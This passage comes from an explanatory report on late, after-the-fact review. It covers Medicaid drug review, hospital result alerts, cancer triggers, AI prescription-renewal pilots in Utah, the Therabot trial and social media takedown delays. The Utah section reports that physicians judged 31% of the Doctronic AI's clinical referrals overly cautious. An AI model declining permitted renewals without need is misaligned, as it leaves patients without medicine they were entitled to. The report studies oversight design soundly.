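Insurers have tried late review on a far larger scale. In 1990 the US Congress required every state's Medicaid program, which pays for the health care of people on low incomes, to introduce *retrospective drug utilization review* by 1993. Each month, software screens the claims for prescriptions already dispensed and flags "exceptions" that break a rule, such as a patient receiving two narcotic painkillers at the same time. A reviewer then decides whether to alert the prescriber, usually by post. A typical letter includes the patient's name, the rule and a statement that treatment remains the doctor's decision.

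A letter might lead the doctor to change that patient's treatment, or to prescribe more carefully for other patients in future. Hennessy and Strom (2003), in *The Ineffectiveness of Retrospective Drug Utilization Review*, call these two benefits of late review direct effects and spillover effects. They summarise a study of six state programs that they and their colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA the same year. The team applied the programs' current rules to archived claims from before the reviews began, so that it could compare exceptions and hospital admissions before and after.

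The team found neither benefit. Each state had between 8 and 13 exceptions per 1,000 prescriptions, and the rate did not change significantly once the team allowed for existing trends. The share of patients who went into hospital within 120 days of an exception was virtually the same before and after the reviews began (22% and 23%). Admissions for problems that particular exceptions might have caused, such as stomach bleeding, did not fall either.

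One likely reason is that the programs sent very few letters. The software found more than 600,000 exceptions a year across the six states, while a program sent between 761 and 3,236 alerts. Even if all six had sent the highest number, the letters would have concerned only about 3% of exceptions. Suppose that one letter in five changed a patient's treatment, and that the change cut the patient's risk of going into hospital from 23% to 18%. The average risk among all patients with exceptions would then fall by

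0.03 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.03 percentage points,

which is far too little to show up in the comparison. The team could not compare only the patients whose doctors received letters, because reviewers had chosen those cases by personal judgement and there was no equivalent group from earlier years. The study is therefore strong evidence that the programs did little for Medicaid patients as a whole, but weaker evidence that a letter doesn't help the patient it concerns.

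Low coverage may not be the whole explanation, though. The team also found no drop in hospital admissions among patients whose prescriptions broke the five rules that produced the most alerts. States that sent letters about a larger share of exceptions did no better at reducing them. Hennessy and Strom suggest that some rules may have been wrong, and that doctors may have had good reasons for prescriptions that broke them. They also mention the delay. If the kidney injuries from painkillers in the previous section are any guide, about three quarters of the harm would have happened within 30 days, so a reviewer who screens claims monthly and then posts a letter would often be too late to prevent it.

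Other evidence is slightly more favorable. Evaluators of three retrospective interventions in state Medicaid programs found immediate effects on the prescribing physicians. Letters can evidently change what some doctors do, but reducing questionable prescriptions does not necessarily reduce hospitalizations.

### Results that arrive after the patient has gone home

Hospitals often discharge patients before the laboratory has finished their tests. Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System*, cite Roy and colleagues' finding that 41% of patients left with results pending. About 9.4% of those results could have changed the patient's care, but doctors knew about only 38% of them. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* cites a study of 77,349 microbiology results in which 11% of the positive cultures became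 final after discharge. Of these late positives, 4.2% were clinically important and nobody had dealt with them before discharge.

Dalal and colleagues built an automatic notification system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. When a clerk recorded a patient's discharge, the software listed the unfinished tests and looked up the hospital doctor in charge. Just after midnight each day, it checked for final results and emailed them to that doctor. It also copied the patient's primary care doctor if that doctor belonged to the same health network. To limit alert overload, the software left out some routine tests and sent at most one email per patient per day for each group of tests.

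The Boston team had learned from the failure of an earlier results system at the hospital that someone must be clearly responsible for each result. Copying in a second doctor can be risky. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* cites research in which sending a report to two doctors doubled the risk that neither would follow it up. The team therefore made the hospital doctor responsible and worded the emails to encourage the two doctors to agree on who would take over.

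In the first randomised trial, of 441 patients, the emails roughly doubled awareness. Among hospital doctors who answered a survey, 76% of those in the email group knew about the late results, compared with 38% under usual care. For primary care doctors, the figures were 57% and 33%. Hospital doctors in the email group were also more likely to know about results that needed action (59% compared with 29%), but there were few such results, and after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance.

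The team then ran a second trial to see whether doctors acted on the results. Independent physicians reviewed 3,378 late results and judged that 253 needed action. The records showed some action on 60.7% of these in the email group and 56.3% under usual care, which is not a significant difference. But the emails brought action sooner, after a median of 9 days instead of 14. Fewer patients in the email group returned to hospital within 30 days (22.8% against 31.1%), but with so few patients that difference could be chance too.

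Some doctors may have acted without recording it, so the true rates could be higher in both groups. Even so, the emails doubled awareness without doubling action. They worked better for patients whose primary care doctor belonged to the hospital's network, where the records showed action on 70% of results, compared with 50% under usual care. Doctors in the network received their own copies of the emails, while the hospital doctor had to contact those outside it separately.

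### Searching records for missed signs of cancer

Late review clearly changed care in at least one randomised trial, published in 2015 by Daniel Murphy, Hardeep Singh and colleagues. The trial tested *electronic triggers*, which search medical records for patterns that suggest a missed diagnosis. The triggers flagged patients who had a possible sign of lung, bowel or prostate cancer but no record of the expected follow-up, and excluded those with a good medical reason not to have further tests.

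The team applied the triggers to the records of about 118,400 patients who saw 72 primary care clinicians at a veterans' facility and a private health system. It randomly assigned half the clinicians to hear about their delayed patients, while the other half gave usual care. The triggers flagged 1,256 patients, or 11.8% of the 10,673 with abnormal findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic 'trigger' can identify cancer red flags, reduce diagnostic delays*. The researchers read each flagged patient's chart and found that 749 needed follow-up. The triggers alone therefore had a positive predictive value of 60%, but the chart review removed most of the false alarms before any clinician heard about them.

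Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016) report in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* that 73.4% of patients in the intervention group had received follow-up within seven months of the abnormal finding, compared with 52.2% in the control group. That is about 78 extra people among the 369 whose clinicians the researchers contacted. For possible bowel cancer, the median time to evaluation fell from 200 days to 104. Evaluation also came sooner for possible prostate cancer, but the 19 patients with possible lung cancer were too few for a reliable comparison.

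Meyer and colleagues also looked at which kind of message led to action. They first sent a secure email with the patient's name, the test and its date. A week later they checked the record, and if it showed no follow-up, they phoned the clinician or the clinician's nurse, trying up to three times. If they could reach neither, they told the clinic director.

| Step | Cases | Followed up |
|---|---|---|
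| Secure email | 369 | 41 (11.1%) |
| Phone calls | 328 | 225 (68.6%) |
| Clinic director | 11 | 5 (45.5%) |

The phone calls look about six times as effective as the emails, but the comparison is imperfect. Every clinician who received a call had already received an email, and some would have followed up eventually without either, as many in the control group did. On the other hand, the researchers called only when email had failed, and those cases were probably harder. The calls worked equally well whether the researchers spoke to the clinician or the nurse, so a service might not need to interrupt a doctor every time.

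The trial showed that reviewers can find overlooked patients and get most of them evaluated, often months earlier than they otherwise would have been. It did not show that faster evaluation improved anyone's health. Doctors confirmed cancer in 13 patients in the intervention group and 10 in the control group, and the researchers had not designed the trial to detect differences in survival.

### Why some reviews led to action

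Part of the difference is how much time the reviewers had. Patients in the control group with possible bowel cancer waited a median of 200 days for evaluation, so a message could arrive weeks late and still bring it forward by months. Radiologists usually have at least a day before a missed fracture does much further damage. The Medicaid reviewers often had too little time, because a patient could finish a short course of treatment before the letter arrived.

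Telling one named person about the problem also helps, but it isn't enough. The Medicaid letters went to the prescriber and named the patient, and the Boston emails went to the doctor responsible for the result. The cancer researchers also wrote to a named clinician, but their emails alone led to follow-up in only one case in nine.

The recipient also needs to know what to do next. A clinician who learns that a patient has had no follow-up after a suspicious test can order the follow-up. An emergency doctor who learns that a radiologist has found a missed fracture can call the patient back for a splint. A Medicaid letter, however, gave the prescriber a rule to consider, and they might reasonably decide that it didn't apply to the patient.

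The cancer researchers also checked whether anyone had acted, and phoned if nobody had. Hennessy and Strom describe no such step for the Medicaid letters, nor do Dalal and colleagues for the Boston emails. This step may have mattered more than anything in the message. The five practices differ in too many other ways to prove it, but the increase from 41 patients followed up after the emails to 266 after the calls is hard to explain otherwise.

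### How far this evidence applies to AI services

An AI service probably won't match the hospitals' results without similar arrangements. The radiologists re-read every image. If the hospital in Seoul had re-read a random 5% of its scans, it would have found about 38 of the 759 errors that led to a recall. Its reviewers were also more experienced than the first readers, and they saw the same images. A clinician who reads a chat log has only what the user chose to type, with no examination or test results.

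Reviews of a chatbot's advice may also differ from these practices in who receives the warning. In most of these practices, the reviewer could alert a clinician who knew the patient or had access to the record, and who could order a test or change a prescription. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice at home may have no such clinician, so the service has to persuade the user directly, and it may not have the user's phone number. Even a trauma center that routinely took patients' details could not contact 178 of them.

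Error rates among clinicians can't be used to estimate error rates for AI. An emergency doctor who overlooks a fracture at 3 a.m. may well spot the next one, whereas a chatbot may repeat its error to everyone who asks. This makes fixing the system more promising for AI than it was for Medicaid, where thousands of doctors each had to learn from the letters sent to them.

The cancer trial offers a more useful warning about users who have already received the faulty answer. A service that sends corrections by email or in its app should measure how many users change what they are doing and, when the danger is serious, have someone phone those who don't respond.

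## What have AI health services with late review found so far?

To learn whether late review protects its users, a health service has to count the faulty outputs its reviewers caught, the ones they missed, and the people they reached in time. AI services have mostly published the first count. The eye hospital in Bangalore also timed its reviews, and a trial of a therapy chatbot recorded how often staff stepped in. Utah has gone furthest in planning. It has a written schedule for moving AI prescription renewals from approval before release to review afterward.

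### Corrections in the Therabot trial

A team at Dartmouth College tested its psychotherapy chatbot, Therabot, in a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2025. The team enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. It gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written.

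Press accounts conflict on whether staff read the chatbot's messages before or after participants did. Staff must have read the 13 corrected messages afterwards, because they would have no reason to send a correction for a message that never went out. The count doesn't distinguish a correction sent after ten minutes, which might arrive before the participant has acted on bad advice, from one sent after two days, which would be too late.

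The 15 safety contacts are a different kind of benefit from catching the chatbot's mistakes. If a participant mentions suicidal thoughts, staff may want to phone even when the chatbot's reply was faultless. These contacts are valuable, but a service that added the two counts together would overstate how often its reviewers caught mistakes.

Nobody can work out from 13 corrections how many faulty messages there were. The total would be about 16 if staff recognised 80% of the faulty messages they read, but 65 if they recognised 20%. To estimate the share they recognised, a second team would have to read a random sample of the same conversations without knowing what the first team had found.

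Comparing participants with the waiting list doesn't show what supervision added either. People on the list had no chatbot, so the trial can only show the combined effect of Therabot and its supervising staff. Separating the two would take a third group using Therabot without anyone reading the messages, which few ethics committees would allow for people at risk of suicide. Some of the participants whom staff contacted would have come to no harm anyway.

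The counts are more useful for estimating workload. Staff made 28 contacts for 106 people in four weeks. At that rate, staff at a service with 100,000 similar users would need to make about 26,000 contacts every four weeks, and they would also need time for reading.

### Utah's plan for withdrawing the physician

Utah's "regulatory sandbox" temporarily suspends certain rules so that a company can try a new product under supervision. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has used it to renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. The software also compares the prescription with Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed medicines. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.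 It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal sets out the schedule for human review. The proposal is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides had signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet describes a similar schedule at a second company, Legion Health, for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants.

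| Phase | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval before release | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement between physician and AI |
| 2. After-the-fact review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| 3. After-the-fact review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Part 3C of the Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Legion's system must immediately hand a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Most of these are serious or fast-moving dangers that a retrospective review could catch too late.

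Press accounts of Doctronic's later phases differ from the signed agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and 10% of those that followed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases and the third as random sampling. Neither account includes the stage in which physicians review every renewal afterwards, which the signed agreement requires for 1,000 patients. The company may have been describing a newer version, since the agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing.

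Whether physicians read every renewal or only a sample makes a large difference for patients. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 renewals are unsafe and that physicians recognise 70% of the unsafe ones they read. They would find 14 if they read all 1,000, but only one or two if they read 10%.

Part 3C also sets no deadline for the retrospective reviews. The state has said only that they must come "soon after" the prescription. The company says a prescription can nearly always be waiting at the pharmacy less than 30 minutes after the patient opens the chat. A physician may therefore have very little time to cancel an unsafe renewal before the patient collects it. Pharmacists are another safeguard, because the agreement requires Doctronic to label AI renewals as such and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

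Even a slower review can help, because patients take a renewed medicine over weeks. If a physician finds an unsuitable 90-day renewal after a week, the patient may still have 83 days' supply left. Monthly sampling works much less well for short renewals. If physicians did all their reviews at the end of each month, the average renewal would be about 15 days old, and a patient with a 30-day supply would already have taken about half of it.

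All of this assumes that someone contacts the patient. Under Part 3C, reviewers evaluate whether the renewal was clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history and screened properly for interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned about them. Their findings would help the company repair the system, but Part 3C does not require a reviewer who finds an unsafe renewal to phone the patient or cancel the prescription. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with individual patients "as needed". That may be enough during phase one, because the physician can withhold approval. In the later phases, protecting a patient from an unsafe renewal would depend on follow-up that the review plan does not define.

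### Results from the first nine months

In May 2026 the state published data from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. When it referred these cases to physicians on clinical grounds, they considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

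Out of 100 cases, the AI would have recommended about 72 renewals. Physicians would have approved roughly 66 of these on first review and another four after a second review. Neither physician would have approved the remaining two or so on the information available.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it seems because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second reading could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second physician had also read the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 6% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. Physicians also disagree with one another over renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That is a fair standard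 for the AI's judgement, but it doesn't show which of two disagreeing physicians was right.

If Legion's measure works like Doctronic's, both 91% and 97% fall short of the 98% that the state requires of Legion. A company can also raise its agreement rate by choosing reviewers who rarely object. Doctronic's own physicians produced the May results, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

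The disagreements between Doctronic's physicians and its AI seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the company had rated them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and the state reported that it had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incident from the company or the public. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. If a patient on a renewed blood thinner goes to hospital with a bleed, and neither she nor the hospital tells Doctronic, the incident may not appear in the monthly report.

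In October, the radio station KUER published a larger set of figures, covering January to September. Doctronic had reported the data to the state, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the findings. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, were checking the company's results for the state.

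Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is under 26%, far below the 72% reported in May. The May figure probably leaves out requests that ended before the AI made any clinical judgement, while the October figure includes them. A request can end early because, for example, the medicine isn't on the approved list or the name on the bottle doesn't match the patient's. The October figure gives a better idea of how much work the AI saved people, which was less than the May results suggested.

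If all 13 safety flags came from renewals the AI completed, they amount to at least 2.2% of those renewals. That is close to the 3% that neither physician would approve in the May data, so the two sets of results roughly agree on how often the AI recommends something two physicians reject.

### The same 13 cases under late review

None of these results shows how well late review works. Doctronic was still in phase one in August, when co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were "doctors in the loop". So at least seven of the nine months in the October data come from a period when a physician had to approve every renewal before the pharmacy received it. An unsafe recommendation from that period should not have reached the patient unless the approving physician also made a mistake.

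The plan was always to move through this phase quickly. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more months. By August, most of the original term had passed and the retrospective phase had not begun. One possible reason is caution, since the state requires consistent safety in phase one before phase two can begin. Phase one would also last much longer than the agreement implies if the company counts 250 renewals for each category of medicine, as Fortune reported.

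The 13 flagged renewals give some idea of what the later phases would change. In phase two, all 13 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy, and physicians would read about them later. They could still help most of these patients if they read the cases within a few days and someone made the calls. In phase three, with 5–10% of renewals in the monthly sample, physicians would on average see about one of the 13. The chance that they would see none at all is

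0.95^13 ≈ 0.51

with a 5% sample, and 0.90^13 ≈ 0.25 with a 10% sample. So the same physicians who caught 13 unsafe recommendations in phase one might well catch none in phase three and report a clean month.

The founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the service in its first year. If Doctronic issued 20,000 renewals and two physicians would have rejected 2.2% of them, 440 patients would be affected. Monthly sampling would include between 22 and 44 of them, and no physician would have looked at the other cases. Most of those other patients might come to no harm, since the state considered the early disagreements mild.

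This projection also assumes that the AI stays as cautious as it was. The physicians thought that 31% of its clinical referrals were unnecessary, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could spare many patients a delay, and people who run out of heart or blood-pressure medicine can come to harm. But the 91% and 97% figures come from the cautious version. If the company loosens the criteria just before physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the borderline cases that used to go to a physician will go unchecked until later. It would be safer to repeat phase one with the new version before ending advance approval.

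### The medical board's objections

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter dated 20 April to suspend the Doctronic program immediately. They had learned of the program only after it went live. Their main medical argument was that renewing a prescription is a fresh clinical decision, in which a physician checks for side effects and new drug interactions, adjusts the dose, and asks whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

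Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, has given a more specific example. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that blood thinners on Doctronic's list can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. This case is awkward for late review because a patient with an ulcer could have a serious bleed on any day, including the day before the physician reads her file, even though the risk looks slow and predictable after she has taken the drug safely for a long time.

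The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch, that Doctronic must report every month, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. Officials refused to suspend the pilot because, they said, a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision and it was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care".

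This is a convincing defence of phase one. If a physician approves each renewal, the patient is protected roughly as well as with an ordinary refill request, provided that the physician has adequate information and reads carefully. But the argument no longer holds once phase two begins, and the board was objecting to the whole program. For the later phases, the state would need evidence that physicians find unsafe renewals quickly enough and that patients then stop taking the medicine. Agreement rates from phase one measure how good the AI's recommendations are, so they can't show what happens after a bad one goes out.

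Other doctors' groups have sided with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and other members, wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The American Medical Association has warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing in principle but told the Associated Press that it should have to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors. None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the program in July was a physician. The state has since formed a joint working group with the medical board.

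The state's side also has some merit. Over a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to one estimate the state uses, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Without an AI renewal, someone with three tablets left may run out of medicine before they can see a physician. The pilot could eventually show how common that is, but the state says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet because it scheduled most measurements of benefits for the later phases.

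### What neither the AI nor the reviewer can see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues pointed out in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026 that public documents do not show that Doctronic's AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The same limit applies to a reviewer who works from what the AI has gathered, as the physicians in the May data did when they judged the renewals.

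Suppose 100 patients renew a blood-pressure medicine, and three of them have dangerously high potassium, which only a blood test would show. The AI recommends all 100 renewals, and a physician who reads the same conversations approves them all. The AI and the physician agree on every case, but three patients are in danger. The physician would miss them whether the review came before or after the renewals were issued.

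The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes this problem seriously in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctronic's main outside source, Surescripts, shows which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed. A full health record may also contain kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office accepts that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It also rejects a simple comparison with emergency departments, where doctors often prescribe without full records but can examine the patient.

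The state decided to require Doctronic to recommend either retrieving the patient's health record or having a free video appointment, but to let the patient decline, with the reason recorded. It had also considered making one of the two a condition of renewal, or changing nothing. It chose the recommendation partly because many of the people the pilot is meant to help have no regular doctor and therefore no record to retrieve. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with limited information.

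Two of the state's other reasons are weaker. One is that phase one requires a physician to review every renewal, but that doesn't protect patients in phase three. The other is that the approved list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list in the signed agreement includes metformin, levothyroxine and several ACE inhibitors, and the memorandum itself names kidney and thyroid tests as relevant to such treatments. The list also includes a diuretic and ibuprofen, and taking both with an ACE inhibitor can injure the kidneys. Doctronic's AI asks patients about their other medicines, but people often buy ibuprofen without a prescription. Surescripts would not show those purchases, so both the AI and the physician would depend on the patient to mention the drug.

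The state did propose stronger measures for the riskiest drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar medicines from the list. Before each renewal of the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and any planned procedures, and to refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. It also recommended that these patients start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at around day 90, and have current laboratory results on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90.

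These rules protect patients in a way that reading the chats afterwards can't. The questions and required laboratory results come before the prescription goes out, and the scheduled visits produce information that was never in the chat. A physician who takes blood at day 90 may find a problem that rereading the conversation would not reveal. If Utah does move to sampling, such rules will probably protect its patients more than the monthly review of 5–10% of renewals.

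### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah announced further pilots that go beyond renewals. They include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the hospital groups Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that the acne pilot lets an AI system issue a patient's first prescription and that doctors must review every case.

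Late review suits renewals better than first prescriptions. Someone who renews a medicine has usually taken it for months, so an allergy or a severe early reaction would probably have appeared already. Doctronic's founders have said they hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk situations, and gave antibiotics as an example. But some antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones, can do harm after a dose or two, so a physician who read the case the next morning would often be too late. Even if Utah gets good results from reviewing renewals afterwards, they would not justify the same delay for a drug the patient has never taken.

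## How quickly must moderators act to reduce what people see?

Social media platforms rely on after-the-fact review for most posts. A post usually goes public as soon as the user submits it. Software blocks some posts at that point, but human moderators mostly see the others later, after someone complains or a program flags them.

A prescription renewal in Utah affects one patient, whereas a post may reach thousands of people one after another. A moderator who removes the post can't help people who have already read it, but spares later readers. A recurring chatbot fault also reaches people one after another, and users may keep triggering it at the same rate for months. Interest in a post usually fades within hours or days, so removing it late protects far fewer people.

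### Half of the views in 80 minutes

The *half-life* of a post is the time it takes to get half of its views or, in some studies, half of its shares and comments. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured it using views, soon after Twitter (now X) began to publish view counts. For about 5,000 tweets, they checked the count 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after 24 hours, and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. In a separate sample, the rate of new views peaked an average of 72 seconds after posting.

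Most of these tweets reached very few people, so the half-life of a widely shared tweet could be quite different. The measure also excludes views after the first day, and about a third of the tweets gained more than 10% in views over the next two days.

Facebook posts draw engagement for somewhat longer. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) tracked public posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The sample was 2.6 million posts from 17,504 pages, according to Northeastern University's article *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*. A post took a median of three hours to get half of its likes, shares and comments, and 83.5% of them came in the first 48 hours.

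Attention fades much more slowly on YouTube. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed videos for 120 days and found that most were still drawing views at the end, though people had usually stopped tweeting about them well before then. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. Its Twitter figure is less than a third of the one Pfeffer and colleagues measured, so these numbers depend heavily on what researchers count and which posts they include. Even so, a moderator who takes a day to act will miss most of the activity around a post on X but little of the activity around a YouTube video.

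### How long illegal posts stay online

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) created a public database in which platforms explain their moderation decisions. Each entry records when the content went up and when the platform acted. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers about 513,000 entries from 2024 in which one of five platforms gave illegality as its reason.

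They summarised the takedown delays with an exponential survival curve. The share of illegal posts still online after t days is

P(t) = e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the mean takedown delay. With a mean of 31 days, 97% of the posts are still online after one day and 37% after 31 days. The last column below applies the same formula to each platform's estimated mean.

| Platform | Entries | Estimated mean delay | Removed within one day |
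|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 15% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 3% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 1% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 0.7% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 0.3% |

The curve fits the shorter delays reasonably well but underestimates how many posts stay up for a very long time, so the true mean delays are probably longer than estimated.

YouTube acted nearly fifty times more slowly than TikTok overall, and much of that gap comes from the kind of content involved. About 92% of YouTube's entries concern copyright, where the mean delay was 276 days. For hate speech, the delays were similar, at 12 days for YouTube and 10 for TikTok. The platforms did differ on child endangerment, which TikTok removed after a mean of one day and YouTube after 88.

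The database also has gaps. Platforms write their own entries, and they classify more than 99% of the content they act on as a breach of their own rules, so they don't have to assess whether it is illegal. The entries marked illegal are therefore a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Truong and colleagues left out X because its data looked suspicious. The database omits illegal posts that nobody has removed.

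### A simulated network

Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect of delayed removal, because it would be unethical to leave illegal posts online as an experiment. The simulated network has 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, derived from Twitter data. At each step, an account may write a new post, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts are illegal. The model removes each illegal post with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ) per step, which reproduces the survival curve above. A removed post disappears from every feed at once.

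The team ran the model 70 times without removal and 70 times at each removal setting. It then compared three outcomes: *prevalence* (the share of illegal posts in people's feeds), *impressions* (how often people saw an illegal post) and *reach* (how many people saw at least one).

When the mean delay was under nine hours, removal cut prevalence, impressions and reach by roughly 95–100%. When the mean delay was one day, it cut impressions and reach by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had a negligible effect on prevalence. Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have estimated delays longer than that. TikTok and Facebook fall in between, where removal has some effect.

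The direction of this result is hardly in doubt, but the nine-hour figure probably makes moderation look too easy. The model seems to advance a day at a time, because it sets the accounts' activity from daily averages and the chance of removal from a delay in days. With a mean delay of nine hours, the chance that the model removes a post in any one step is

1 − e^(−24/9) ≈ 0.93,

and with a mean of one day it is 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63. Those numbers are very close to the reductions the simulation produced. Daily steps can't represent a tweet that gets half of its views in 80 minutes.

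The formula for the race between harm and review, h/(h + r), gives a rough check. If views fade exponentially with a half-life of 79.5 minutes, the average view comes 1.9 hours after posting. With a mean takedown delay of nine hours, removal would come before

1.9/(1.9 + 9) ≈ 17%

of the views, a long way short of 95%. This estimate is too pessimistic, since it ignores the trickle of later views, but it suggests that platforms where posts spread quickly need to act well within nine hours.

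The simulation may err the other way for YouTube. It uses a Twitter-like network for every platform, although people keep watching videos for weeks. It also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing, late removal prevents less exposure than it does in the simulation. Truong and colleagues checked several other assumptions, including the amount of illegal content, how many accounts post it and the shape of the network, and none changed the result significantly.

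### Why removal after a day can still help

Schneider and Rizoiu reached a more hopeful conclusion about fast-moving content. They used a *self-exciting* model, in which each post temporarily raises the chance of more posts, just as each case of a disease can cause more. Its two main quantities are the half-life and the "potential harm" n, the average number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly triggers.

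They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 on two topics, #climatescam (479,051 posts) and #americafirst (278,899). For #climatescam, the median n was 0.75. One harmful post then leads, on average, to a chain of

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts,

including itself. Now suppose moderators remove every harmful post exactly 24 hours after it appears. Each post has less time to trigger others, and n falls to about 0.65. The chain shrinks to about 2.8 posts, which is the 29% reduction that Schneider and Rizoiu report.

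Moderators can still prevent some reactions a day after a post appears, even though the median half-life on this topic was only 7.5 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that reactions fade by a power law, quickly at first and then slowly. By their formula, about 14% of a post's direct reactions come after the first day, whereas exponential decay would leave almost none after 24 hours, which is more than 190 half-lives. Preventing that 14% shortens the whole chain by 29%, because each prevented post would have triggered others.

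The same rule helps less where posts trigger fewer others. For #americafirst, n was 0.44, and removal at 24 hours avoided 13% of the harm. To avoid 20%, moderators would have had to act within 2.2 hours. The paper finds that late removal reduces harm most for the most contagious content.

Facebook's figures support the idea that engagement has a long tail. If engagement halved every three hours, less than 0.01% of it would come after 48 hours. In the Northeastern data, 16.5% did.

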